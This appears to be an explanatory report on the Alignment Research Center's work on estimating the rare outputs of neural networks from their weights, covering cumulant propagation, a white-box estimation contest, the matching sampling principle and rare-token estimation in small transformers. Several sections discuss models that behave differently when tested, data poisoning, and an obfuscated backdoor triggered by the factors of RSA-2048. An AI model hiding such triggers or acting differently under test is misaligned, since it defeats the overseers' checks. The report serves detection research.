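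For K = 2, updating the covariance matrix takes about n³ multiplications per layer, roughly as many as running the network on n inputs. With this amount of computation, sampling has a mean squared error of about 1/n, whereas the error of covariance propagation is of order 1/n². In general, the error of propagation to order K is of order 1/nᴷ.

That argument leaves out the effect of depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree when L is large. For K = 4, going from two hidden layers to eight would multiply this bound by 4⁴ = 256, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth.

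The experiments used ReLU networks with 4 to 256 units per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers, and values of K from 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues obtained the ground truth by running each network on 2³⁴ inputs, about 17 billion. They compared methods by mean squared error for the same number of arithmetic operations. At a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm had about a thousandth of sampling's error on networks with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth on networks with four. On networks with eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

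The cumulant algorithms did poorly on narrow networks, especially deep ones, and a higher K could increase the error there. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, had an error up to ten times lower than plain sampling, but cumulants gave a much larger gain on the shallower networks. Their advantage over sampling is measured in operations, and Alignment Research Center reports that the algorithms are often slower than sampling on real hardware because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code.

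### Rare events and training

The more important test for safety concerns rare events. Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 and replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. They ran the algorithm with K = 3 on 205 random networks and compared it with sampling that used a similar amount of computation, enough for 5,695 runs.

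Sampling with N = 5,695 runs is of little use for estimating probabilities below 1/N, because guessing zero every time gives a smaller mean squared error. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about 1.8 in a million. Sampling would need more than six million runs to match this. Cumulant propagation outperformed every alternative that Wu and colleagues tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

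This is good evidence that an estimate from the weights can capture probabilities too small to measure by sampling. But the rare event here is an unusually large value produced by many small random influences, and a nearly Gaussian description predicts such events well. A failure that depends on a specific learned trigger could be very different. A later section covers tests on small trained language models.

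Wu and colleagues also tried using the estimates for training. Ordinary training uses sampled examples, which may never include a rare disaster. Training on a mechanistic estimate could in principle reduce the probability of a disaster that appears in no sample. As a first trial, they trained a small network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. The method worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation per step. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as the smaller network's weights stopped being random.

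### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper and invites others to improve on them. The contest opened in May 2026 on AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions. Contestants submitted a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each unit in the last layer. They could use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

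The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers of 256 units. Phase 1 used 32 layers of the same width (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026), and Phase 2 used 16 layers of 1,024 units. The limit on arithmetic operations rose with network size, so in every round it was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. AIcrowd calculated the ground truth for Phase 1 with about 15,000 times as much computation as an entry could use.

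AIcrowd's *scoring model* multiplies the mean squared error in a network's last layer by the share of the budget the program used, and lower scores are better. A program that exceeds the budget gets the score for an answer of all zeros. Shares below a tenth count as a tenth. Above that floor, plain sampling scores about the same however many runs it makes, because halving the runs doubles the error.

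AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1, at a depth of 32, tended to be variations of sampling. A measurement in the first edition of *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published methods, helps explain why. At a depth of 4, tracking third-order cumulants made the error 46 times smaller than tracking covariances alone. At a depth of 32, it made the error only 1.3 times smaller, and the fourth-order calculation ran out of memory.

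The successful entries chose their inputs carefully instead of drawing them at random. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output, so it is possible to average over the length of the input exactly and sample only its direction. One popular set of directions consists of 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions, together with the opposite of each, for a total of 66,048. Any two directions from different groups meet at the same angle, apart from sign, so the set covers the space very evenly. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reports a mean squared error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ with a design of this kind, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling. (Contestants mostly published under usernames.)

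*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports another contestant's proof that, for 32-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, no other fixed set of the same number of directions with non-negative weights can reduce the expected error of such a design by more than about 0.02%. Any larger gain with the same number of directions therefore has to use negative weights or information about the particular network.

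In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge Phase 1*, Team Puffi combined sampling with cumulants. Its program ran a network on all 66,048 chosen directions and compared the average values at layer 9 with a separate estimate based on cumulants, which are still accurate at that depth. The difference roughly measures how unrepresentative the directions are for that network. The program then predicted how much of this error would reach the last layer and subtracted three-quarters of that amount. On 50 networks, the correction reduced the final error by 17.6%, with a 95% interval from 7.8% to 26.3%.

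Team Puffi also entered an estimator that used cumulants through layer 32. Its error was less than a quarter of the standard third-order method's but, according to jamesrahenry, about eight times that of structured sampling on the same networks.

Which method works better depends on the network's width and depth. jamesrahenry compared a simple analytical method with plain sampling, giving both the same amount of compute. The analytical method did better up to a depth somewhere below 24 at a width of 64, and up to a depth of at least 48 at a width of 1,024. At the size used in Phase 1, the two were about equal. This doesn't contradict the contest results, because equal compute at that width allowed only about 512 samples. Contestants had enough compute for over a hundred times as many, and sampling, unlike an analytical method of fixed order, keeps improving with more compute.

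These conclusions cover only the methods that contestants explained. The organisers removed two extraordinarily accurate entries from the top of the Phase 1 leaderboard. The entry that then took first place had a score about a fifth of Team Puffi's, and it had no published explanation as of August.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, and the ranking of the published methods reversed. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry that tracks third-order cumulants and approximates the fourth-order ones from the covariances. The standard third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. This version used about a quarter of the budget because it compresses the contributions from earlier layers, and its mean squared error was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸. It scored about 200 times better than plain sampling.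 Claude, a language model, wrote all the code under the contestant's direction.

Adding samples no longer helped this entry, because averaging two estimates gains little when one is much more accurate than the other. If their errors are independent, with mean squares A and B, the best weighted average has mean squared error AB/(A + B). This is half of A when B equals A, but only 0.5% below A when B is 200 times A. A mixture can still improve a weaker cumulant method. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that gave a weight of three-quarters to a form of covariance propagation and one-quarter to sampling, and scored about 25% better than its baseline.

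The table compares published scores, most of them from the public leaderboards. The score for covariance propagation mixed with sampling comes from a public set of 100 Phase 2 networks. Scores from the two phases are not comparable, because the networks differ.

| Networks | Method | Score × 10⁸ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: width 256, depth 32 | Cumulants (Team Puffi) | 165 |
| | Plain sampling | 65 |
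| | Structured sampling (skye_nygaard) | 15.5 |
| | Structured sampling with a cumulant correction (Team Puffi) | 9.1 |
| Phase 2: width 1,024, depth 16 | Plain sampling (504aldo's estimate) | about 120 |
| | Covariance propagation (ARC's example) | 39 |
| | Covariance propagation mixed with sampling (*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch*) | 30 |
| | Third-order cumulants (504aldo) | 0.54 |

In September, 504aldo was in about tenth place. The leading entries were more accurate and used less compute, but their creators had not explained their methods. Phase 2 closed to submissions on 17 October 2026. The prizes depend on a fresh run on networks that no contestant has seen, not on the public leaderboard. No final ranking appears to have been published as of early December, so the best method at this size is still unknown.

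### What training changes

All these results depend on the weights being random. The theorems limit the average error over random draws of the weights, which allows large errors on particular networks as long as those networks are rare. Training selects weights rather than drawing them at random, so trained networks could be among the rare exceptions.

The main difficulty, according to the Alignment Research Center, is that its method starts from a Gaussian description of each layer and tracks the simplest departures from it, but in a trained network some specific higher-order departures can matter much more. Suppose training has produced five internal signals, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the fifth always equals the product of the other four. Any four of these signals are independent, so the five have the same cumulants up to order 4 as five independent signals. An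 estimator that tracks cumulants only up to that order (K = 4) would give a probability of 1/2 that the product of all five is −1, when the product is always +1. Random weights are very unlikely to produce such an exact relation, but training may produce one if it reduces the network's errors.

The tests also leave out the situation in which ARC wants to use mechanistic estimates. Winer argued against sampling because a trained network might behave well on every input that resembles a test and badly elsewhere. A random network has no such tendency, so the only disadvantage of sampling in these tests was the compute it required. The tests show that reading the weights can take less compute than running the network, but they provide no evidence that doing so would expose a network that behaves differently when tested.

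The tests are also limited by their inputs. Every test used independent Gaussian numbers, whose cumulants are known exactly, and none changed the input distribution. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs or of questions to a chatbot, so an estimator would have to estimate its starting cumulants from examples. Those examples would lack rare combinations of features, just as an ordinary test set does. Wu and colleagues list trained networks, and inputs known only through examples, as open problems. For trained networks, they expect an estimator will probably need a record of the training process as well as the final weights.

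## Extending the estimates to trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their weights contain no patterns that an estimator would need to account for. Training creates such patterns, so ARC wants to give its estimators advice, which is a formal description of those patterns. The advice must be usable by a program, but people don't need to understand it, and it may be as long as the list of weights.

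### The matching sampling principle

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, sets out how accurate such an estimator should be. Let M(θ, x) be the output of a network with weights θ on a random input x. Sampling with 1/ε² runs has a mean squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. According to the first version of the matching sampling principle, every network design has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has some advice π, such that for every ε > 0:

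- G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
- G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of M(θ, x).
- G is mechanistic, in the informal sense explained earlier.

The length of π may be at most a constant times the length of θ.

This version is too easy to satisfy. The average output is a single number, so the advice can include it and G can return a perfect estimate without analysing the network.

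ARC's repair is to split the input into a context c and a remainder x, and to ask for the average over x once c is known. Let A(c) be that average and V(c) the variance of the output over x. The error condition becomes

E[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − A(c))²] ≤ ε² E[V(c)],

where E averages over random contexts. The advice can't depend on c. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, so advice of the permitted length can't list the answers and has to describe something that helps with most of them. ARC doesn't ask for accuracy on every single context. A context could be a program for the network to run, and advice written beforehand can't explain an arbitrary program.

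The tests on random networks fit this scheme, with the random weights as the context and both θ and the advice empty.

The principle as stated so far claims only that good advice exists. A "train and explain" version adds that an algorithm can find it. Training is an algorithm T that turns a string of random bits s into weights, where s determines the starting weights and the choice of training examples. For every T there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same bits into advice and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. The error condition then averages over s as well as c. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagines E running alongside training and recording structure as it appears. If E took as long as T, producing a network would take twice as much computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

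G doesn't check the advice it gets from E. Suppose T tries a huge number of random settings and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. That average has no structural explanation, but E has access to the search and can report that the network is an outlier, which G must accept without verification. Making the advice checkable would require giving G more time, by a factor equal to the number of weights, which is in the billions for a large network. Without checking, a faulty explaining algorithm would produce a faulty estimate with no warning.

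### The argument for the principle

The argument assumes that any discrepancy too large to be chance has a reason. For example, a simple heuristic argument might estimate that a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs has an average output of 0.5, when the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs, but a mechanistic estimator has to identify its cause.

One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit share inputs, as the two units containing z₂ did in the earlier example. Given advice that identifies the shared inputs, the estimator corrects its estimate without running the circuit.

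The next premise is that the reasons can be written as advice no longer than the network. ARC argues that an object with much more independent structure than its length would itself be an outrageous coincidence.

Whatever the advice leaves unexplained must also behave like chance, so that the estimator can handle it by calculation. Suppose the circuit ignores 90 of its inputs, and the other ten have 1,024 combinations, of which 502 give an output of 1 for no particular reason. The advice says which ten inputs matter, and the estimator runs all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it can run those and assume that half of the rest give 1. If the outputs resemble coin flips, its mean squared error is about a quarter of that from 512 runs on random inputs. This gain is modest, which is why ARC promises only to match sampling in general. ARC expects a much larger gain on trained networks,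 because they have more structure to exploit.

Finally, the "train and explain" version assumes that finding the structure is no harder than creating it was. This is the least secure premise. People can see the reasons in a ten-input circuit, but we can't infer much from that about how hard they are to find in a network that took months to train.

Nobody knows what form the advice should take either. ARC's best guess is some kind of compression. AlphaZero, a game-playing network from DeepMind, learned entirely from games against itself, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight. Together they describe the network very briefly, but using that description means repeating the training. ARC's Mike Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs that each produce the network, ranging from short, slow programs to long, fast ones. A trained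 network might then look like a typical random draw from a more complicated source, and methods for random networks could apply to it.

### A stronger conjecture and its counterexample

Since "mechanistic" has no formal definition, nobody can program a computer to search for estimators that qualify. Hilton and colleagues hoped to get around this with a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always does better than sampling, by enough to have a finite cumulative squared error. Researchers could then have searched for estimators with this measurable property, in the hope that the estimators they found would be mechanistic.

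The cumulative squared error is the sum of an estimator's mean squared errors as its budget grows. Sampling's error after m runs is proportional to 1/m, so its total grows in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit. This sum grows slowly (the first million terms add up to about 14, and the first trillion to about 28). To keep the total finite, an estimator's error has to shrink slightly faster than 1/m, which Hilton and colleagues describe as a logarithmic speedup.

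They found estimators that achieve it for several problems. One is to estimate what fraction of assignments satisfy a random k-CNF formula, which is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause specifies values for k yes-or-no variables and holds if at least one variable has its specified value. With k = 3, a random assignment satisfies a clause with probability 7/8, so the presumption of independence gives a probability of 0.766 for satisfying two clauses. If the clauses share one variable, the correct probability is 0.781 when they specify the same value for it and 0.75 when they specify opposite values. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains how to track such effects in a long formula. The estimator adds one clause at a time, then simplifies its description of the formula so far, keeping the information most likely to matter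 for later clauses.

The speedup is also possible for contractions of random tensors, which are sums of products of entries from multidimensional tables of random numbers. It holds even in the worst case for the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations, so the operations need not be random.

On 4 December 2026, Hilton and colleagues reported that the general conjecture had failed. An internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample is a computation that passes a starting state through many layers of random maps and returns +1 or −1 depending on the final state.

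This refutes only a version of the conjecture in which an estimator's work is measured by how often it looks up values in a random table, rather than by its computing time. Hilton and colleagues think the main conjecture, which concerns computing time, is very likely false too, but fully disproving it may require an unproved assumption that certain problems are hard to compute. The result doesn't affect the estimators for particular problems. Hilton and colleagues are also confident that the counterexample doesn't carry over to the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling, and they treat the result as only slight evidence against that principle.

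The main loss is the formal stand-in for "mechanistic". It was already imperfect, because quasi-Monte Carlo sampling often beats plain sampling in the same way without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues spent about a person-year on the conjecture and now call this a strategic mistake, because AI systems had a good chance of settling such a formal question soon anyway.

### Small trained networks

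The trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to explain are tiny. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained to find the largest of k numbers. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others had proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Proofs that use the network's structure lie between these extremes, and shorter ones give looser bounds.

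The bounds become loose because a proof has to cover the worst possible combination of side effects inside the network. If 100 small interactions can each shift a result by up to 0.01, a proof must allow for a total shift of 1. If the shifts are uncorrelated, the total is typically no more than about 0.1. Gabriel Wu's heuristic argument for the same network roughly follows one of the proofs, but estimates the side effects instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were, but they are not guaranteed.

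An estimate can be close by luck, so ARC also measures how much an argument explains. It calls the method surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts the choices in the explanation that had to be right. ARC's example is a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that returns TRUE for all 256 input combinations. The circuit has two halves that take the same inputs. Each half has seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates, and a final OR gate combines their outputs.

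| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate returns TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, which makes 256 TRUEs in a row much less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves only slightly more than that. But together with the last observation, it shows that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other, so exactly one half is TRUE and the final OR must return TRUE. ARC has no reason to expect a better explanation, because it built the circuit by choosing one half at random and attaching its opposite.

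*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) applies the same standard to trained networks. A person fully understands a network when the total surprise of its accuracy is no greater than the number of bits of selection applied by training. A lookup table can count as a full explanation of memorised facts if no shorter explanation accounts for them.

ARC has also worked on two-layer MLPs with a very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer keeps its random weights and training adjusts only the second. In the terms of the matching sampling principle, the second-layer weights are θ and the first-layer weights are the context. Cumulant propagation isn't reliable for these networks because the high-order cumulants it drops may be the largest.

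The alternative is to write the value just before the output's nonlinear step as a polynomial in the inputs. The coefficients of each degree form a table, and the cumulants of that value are infinite sums of products of these tables. The advice supplies the tables, which are short enough if sampling would use fewer runs than the width of the hidden layer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes that an explaining algorithm could learn them during training. As of November 2025, there was no known way to add up the infinite sums quickly, except when the hidden layer is so wide that brute force is feasible. ARC had not yet tried the method in practice, and thought its complexity might make it slower than sampling.

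AlgZoo shows that even small networks can be hard to understand fully when training has adjusted all their weights. It is a public collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has studied one family longest, recurrent networks trained to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time and update the same hidden units at each step. The largest model that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next model it studied in depth reads ten numbers and has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters (16 + 256 + 160). ARC failed to understand it fully.

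Matching sampling is a less demanding standard than full understanding, but ARC couldn't meet it for most of the larger AlgZoo models. Hilton wrote in January 2026 that matching sampling for the 432-parameter model would be a major research breakthrough. A language model with four billion weights is about ten million times as large. Size isn't the only difficulty, since recurrent networks reuse the same weights, and ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs. In June 2026 Winer acknowledged that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into advice, and said that continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag".

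### Facts that come from the data

A language model given the word "Barack" predicts "Obama". The weights show that it does this, but the reason is American political history, which nobody can derive from the weights. An explanation of the prediction therefore has to include, as an unexplained fact, that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 thought the programme was most likely to fail here. If an explanation can include some regularities without a reason, it might also include, without a reason, the claim that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, which is the claim that needs investigating. Demanding a reason for everything causes the opposite problem. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and an explaining algorithm could use up its budget working out that gravity explains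 both. The researcher put the full plan's chance of success near zero, and reported that people at ARC usually put it at 10 to 20%.

ARC's current answer builds on Winer's distinction between the network and the outside world. The estimator has to derive everything the network computes, including why losing a queen makes a chess program likely to lose the game, but it may learn facts about the inputs from samples. The learned facts should be as simple as possible, to prevent an analyst from counting the network's good behaviour as a fact about the world. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes few bits to state, whereas "inputs on which this network behaves well" is about as complicated as the network itself.

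An analyst would choose a family of possible input distributions, find the one that best fits the samples, and calculate the network's average output for that distribution. Winer's simplest case is a single Gaussian input with known variance and unknown mean. If the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the network fails when the input exceeds 3, it fails 0.135% of the time. Among 1,000 samples, one or two would be failures, so a failure rate estimated by counting them is typically off by 86% of the true rate. The same samples determine the mean to within about 0.03, and the failure rate calculated from that estimated mean is typically off by about 10%.

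The improvement depends on the choice of distribution family. Suppose 1% of inputs come from a second source that always produces the value 5. The true failure rate is then about 1.1%, but the fitted Gaussian gives about 0.16%, and more samples don't help. Counting failures among 1,000 samples would give roughly the right answer. The method no longer assumes that the network treats unseen inputs like seen ones, but it still has to assume something about which unseen inputs exist.

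For photographs or text, the family would have to be far more flexible. ARC suggests using a generative network, which turns random noise into realistic inputs. Together, the generative network and the network under study form one large network whose inputs are Gaussian, as in the tests on random weights. But the generative network has also learned from real data, so the analyst has two trained networks to explain. The generative network may also never produce the rare inputs that matter.

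Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on these problems. He also makes an exception for data poisoning, where somebody deliberately adds examples to the data, because the data are then no longer benign. After a distribution shift, the analyst needs samples from the new source to fit a new description, but there are no such samples for a model that will misbehave in 2032.

### Structure hidden in the weights

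Cryptography suggests that some structure can be impossible to find in a trained network's weights. One of ARC's examples is a model that acts catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The model can recognise the trigger by multiplying two numbers, but a tester would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce it, which is vastly harder. Random sampling has no realistic chance of finding the factors.

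Someone who reads the weights might still notice the multiplication and the comparison with RSA-2048. An attacker could prevent this by scrambling the network, which would make the trigger an undetectable backdoor. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, which Winer describes as a way to rewrite any algorithm so that an efficient observer learns nothing from the code that they couldn't learn by running it. (The formal guarantee is weaker: no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function.) An estimator that received only scrambled weights could put the failure probability close to zero, as in the earlier example with three conditions, and no feasible search of the weights would correct the estimate.

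ARC's reply is that the explaining algorithm can monitor training and add each thing the network learns to the advice before later changes obscure it. In the formal version of the principle, E receives the same random bits as T, so if the training procedure inserts a backdoor, E has access to the secret key. Winer thinks an estimate needs this kind of monitoring to withstand deliberate deception.

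This approach would not help anyone who receives only the finished weights, such as a company that downloads an open model. It also fails for a developer who continues to train an old model whose early training nobody monitored. And it relies on the unproved premise that an explaining algorithm can keep up with training.

### Whether every coincidence has a reason

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme depends on the idea that surprising behaviour always has a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if nobody could prove it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which rearrange the strings of a given length so that each output comes from exactly one input.

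A circuit that acts on strings of 3n bits might never turn a string ending in n zeros into another string ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million strings end in ten zeros, and a random rearrangement of all the strings would send each of them to another such string with probability 1/1,024. We would expect about a thousand such cases, and the probability of none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit produces no such cases, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

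The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and some advice, and accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice must make the program accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice may make it accept. If this had to hold for 100% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think that is false.

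Nobody has proved the conjecture, and ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it even if it is true. Its motivation relies on another unproved statement, that no efficient test can distinguish deep random reversible circuits from random rearrangements. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) calls this second statement wide open, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

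*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks. It derives, by an approximate method, that very wide random networks behave like random functions exactly when their activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. Plain ReLU averages 0.399, so it doesn't meet this condition. The networks may have to be exponentially wide for their outputs to be as close to independent as would be ideal for the conjecture. The paper leaves open whether the conjecture is true.

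The Hadamard conjecture is at least one awkward case for the general principle. It is the conjecture that, for every size divisible by 4, there is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple heuristic reason and couldn't find one.

The Alignment Research Center says it might lose confidence that networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the no-coincidence conjecture turned out to be false. A proof would show only that advice exists for one property of circuits, not that anyone could find such advice while training a network.

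A more basic doubt is whether one formal language can cover both proofs and statistical guesses. The twin prime estimate could just show that simple statistical models often work well in mathematics, as they do elsewhere. A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC came away with this objection, but largely withdrew it in 2025 after considering the no-coincidence principle. A full account of what circuits do would need both kinds of reasoning. For example, a circuit might return 1 if its three inputs are positive integers satisfying a³ + b³ = c³. A statistical argument explains why it rarely returns 1, but explaining why it never does requires the algebraic identity behind the theorem that no such integers exist.

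The mathematician still expects cryptography and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to make some reasons impossible to find, and therefore expects heuristic arguments to be of little use against deception that a system has deliberately encrypted. On this view, ARC would do better to study particular systems closely than to look for a universal language of explanation.

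## Estimating the probability of rare outputs in small language models

Mechanistic estimators do not yet work on trained language models, but methods that run the model and use its internal values can already do better than plain sampling. In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested several of these methods on models small enough to compute the true probabilities by brute force. None is mechanistic in ARC's sense, because each runs the model on some inputs and draws conclusions about the rest.

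### The test

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, so each input has exactly one output. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. Each has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens.

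The inputs came from eight artificial sources, each of which draws every token independently, using fixed frequencies for each position. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, and another produces Spanish words in random order. The text is unrealistic, but its probability is easy to calculate because it is the product of the token frequencies.

The rare event is that one chosen token, such as "tree", gets the highest logit. Wu and Hilton used their 2³² runs to choose up to 256 tokens for each model and source, all with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Plain sampling with the budget of 65,536 runs misses a 10⁻⁵ event about half the time and a 10⁻⁷ event more than 99% of the time.

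### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new source in which the target token comes up more often, then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the frequency of input x in the original source and q(x) its frequency in the new one. An input that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and the estimate is the average over all draws. On average, the estimate equals the target's probability under the original source, provided the new source can produce every input that leads to the target.

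Suppose the model outputs the target only when one particular word comes first and another comes second, and each word has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 at its position. The target then has probability 10⁻⁶. If the new source raises both frequencies to 1 in 10, about 655 of 65,536 draws produce the target. Each of these draws gets a weight of (0.001/0.1)² = 10⁻⁴, so the estimate is about 10⁻⁶, with a typical error of 4%.

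The new source has to cover all the ways of producing the target. Suppose a second pair of words also triggers it, again with probability 10⁻⁶, and the search has missed this pair. The true probability is now 2 × 10⁻⁶. About 95% of the time, no draw contains the second pair, and the estimate is half the true value. In the remaining cases, a single draw with a large weight makes the estimate about ten times too high. Each individual estimate is therefore wrong, even though the estimates are correct on average.

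Wu and Hilton's two versions differ in how they build the new source. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) starts from the original frequencies and runs a batch of 256 inputs. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, and makes the helpful tokens more frequent. It repeats this for 256 batches and averages their estimates. Because ITGIS treats positions separately, it can miss a target that depends on a combination of tokens, such as two matching tokens at the end of the input.

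Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations. It samples whole inputs with frequency proportional to p(x) · exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit and T controls how strongly the method favours high logits. With T = 1, raising the logit by 7 makes an input about 1,100 times more frequent relative to the others. MHIS samples by a random walk that changes one token at a time. It uses gradients to choose candidate replacements, and an acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, the walk visits each input with the right frequency.

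### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Both kinds of importance sampling have to find inputs that produce the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't. It runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and records the 512 internal values, or activations, from which the last step calculates the logits. The rest of the procedure uses only these recorded values:

1. Change the coordinates so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Statisticians call this whitening.
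2. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that would make the target token win, and take its direction.
3. Split each recorded activation into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, including those from different inputs, and report the share of combinations in which the target wins.

With n runs, this makes n² combinations, or about 4.3 billion for 65,536 runs. Sorting the values of a makes it possible to count the successes without checking every pair.

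For example, suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts, a and b, are unusually high. Each is high on one input in 1,000, independently of the other, so the true probability is 10⁻⁶. In 10,000 runs, about ten inputs have a high a and about ten have a high b, but probably none has both, so plain sampling gives an estimate of zero. Pairing every a with every b gives 100 million combinations, of which about 10 × 10 = 100 have both parts high, so the estimate is one in a million, which is correct.

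Suppose that b is high on one in 50 of the inputs where a is high. The true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁵, but QLD still returns about 10⁻⁶, because combining parts from different inputs removes the correlation between them. If a and b are never high together, the true probability is zero, but QLD again returns about 10⁻⁶, and more runs don't correct either error.

Whitening doesn't prevent this, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, two parts might become large in magnitude on the same inputs, with signs that agree as often as they differ. Their correlation would be zero, but they would be large together far more often than independence predicts. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, its accuracy improved and then levelled off, but remained below that of importance sampling. They concluded that the independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

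QLD also needs both parts to affect whether the model outputs the target. If *a* alone determines this, recombining the parts doesn't help. If both parts are Gaussian and contribute equally, QLD needs about 1/√p runs to detect an event of probability p, while plain sampling needs about 1/p. For p = 10⁻⁸, that is 10,000 runs instead of 100 million. If one part contributes twice as much as the other, QLD needs about 28,000 runs.

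### Results on the original benchmark

Ordinary squared error is a poor way to score these estimates. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ is a thousand times too high, yet its squared error is only about 10⁻¹². Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. For a true probability P and an estimate Q, it is

P/Q − ln(P/Q) − 1.

The loss is zero when Q = P and depends only on their ratio. It is 1.40 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.70 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average loss over the eight input sources. The best constant guess represents plain sampling, and the Gaussian fit is a simple baseline that models the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

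| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

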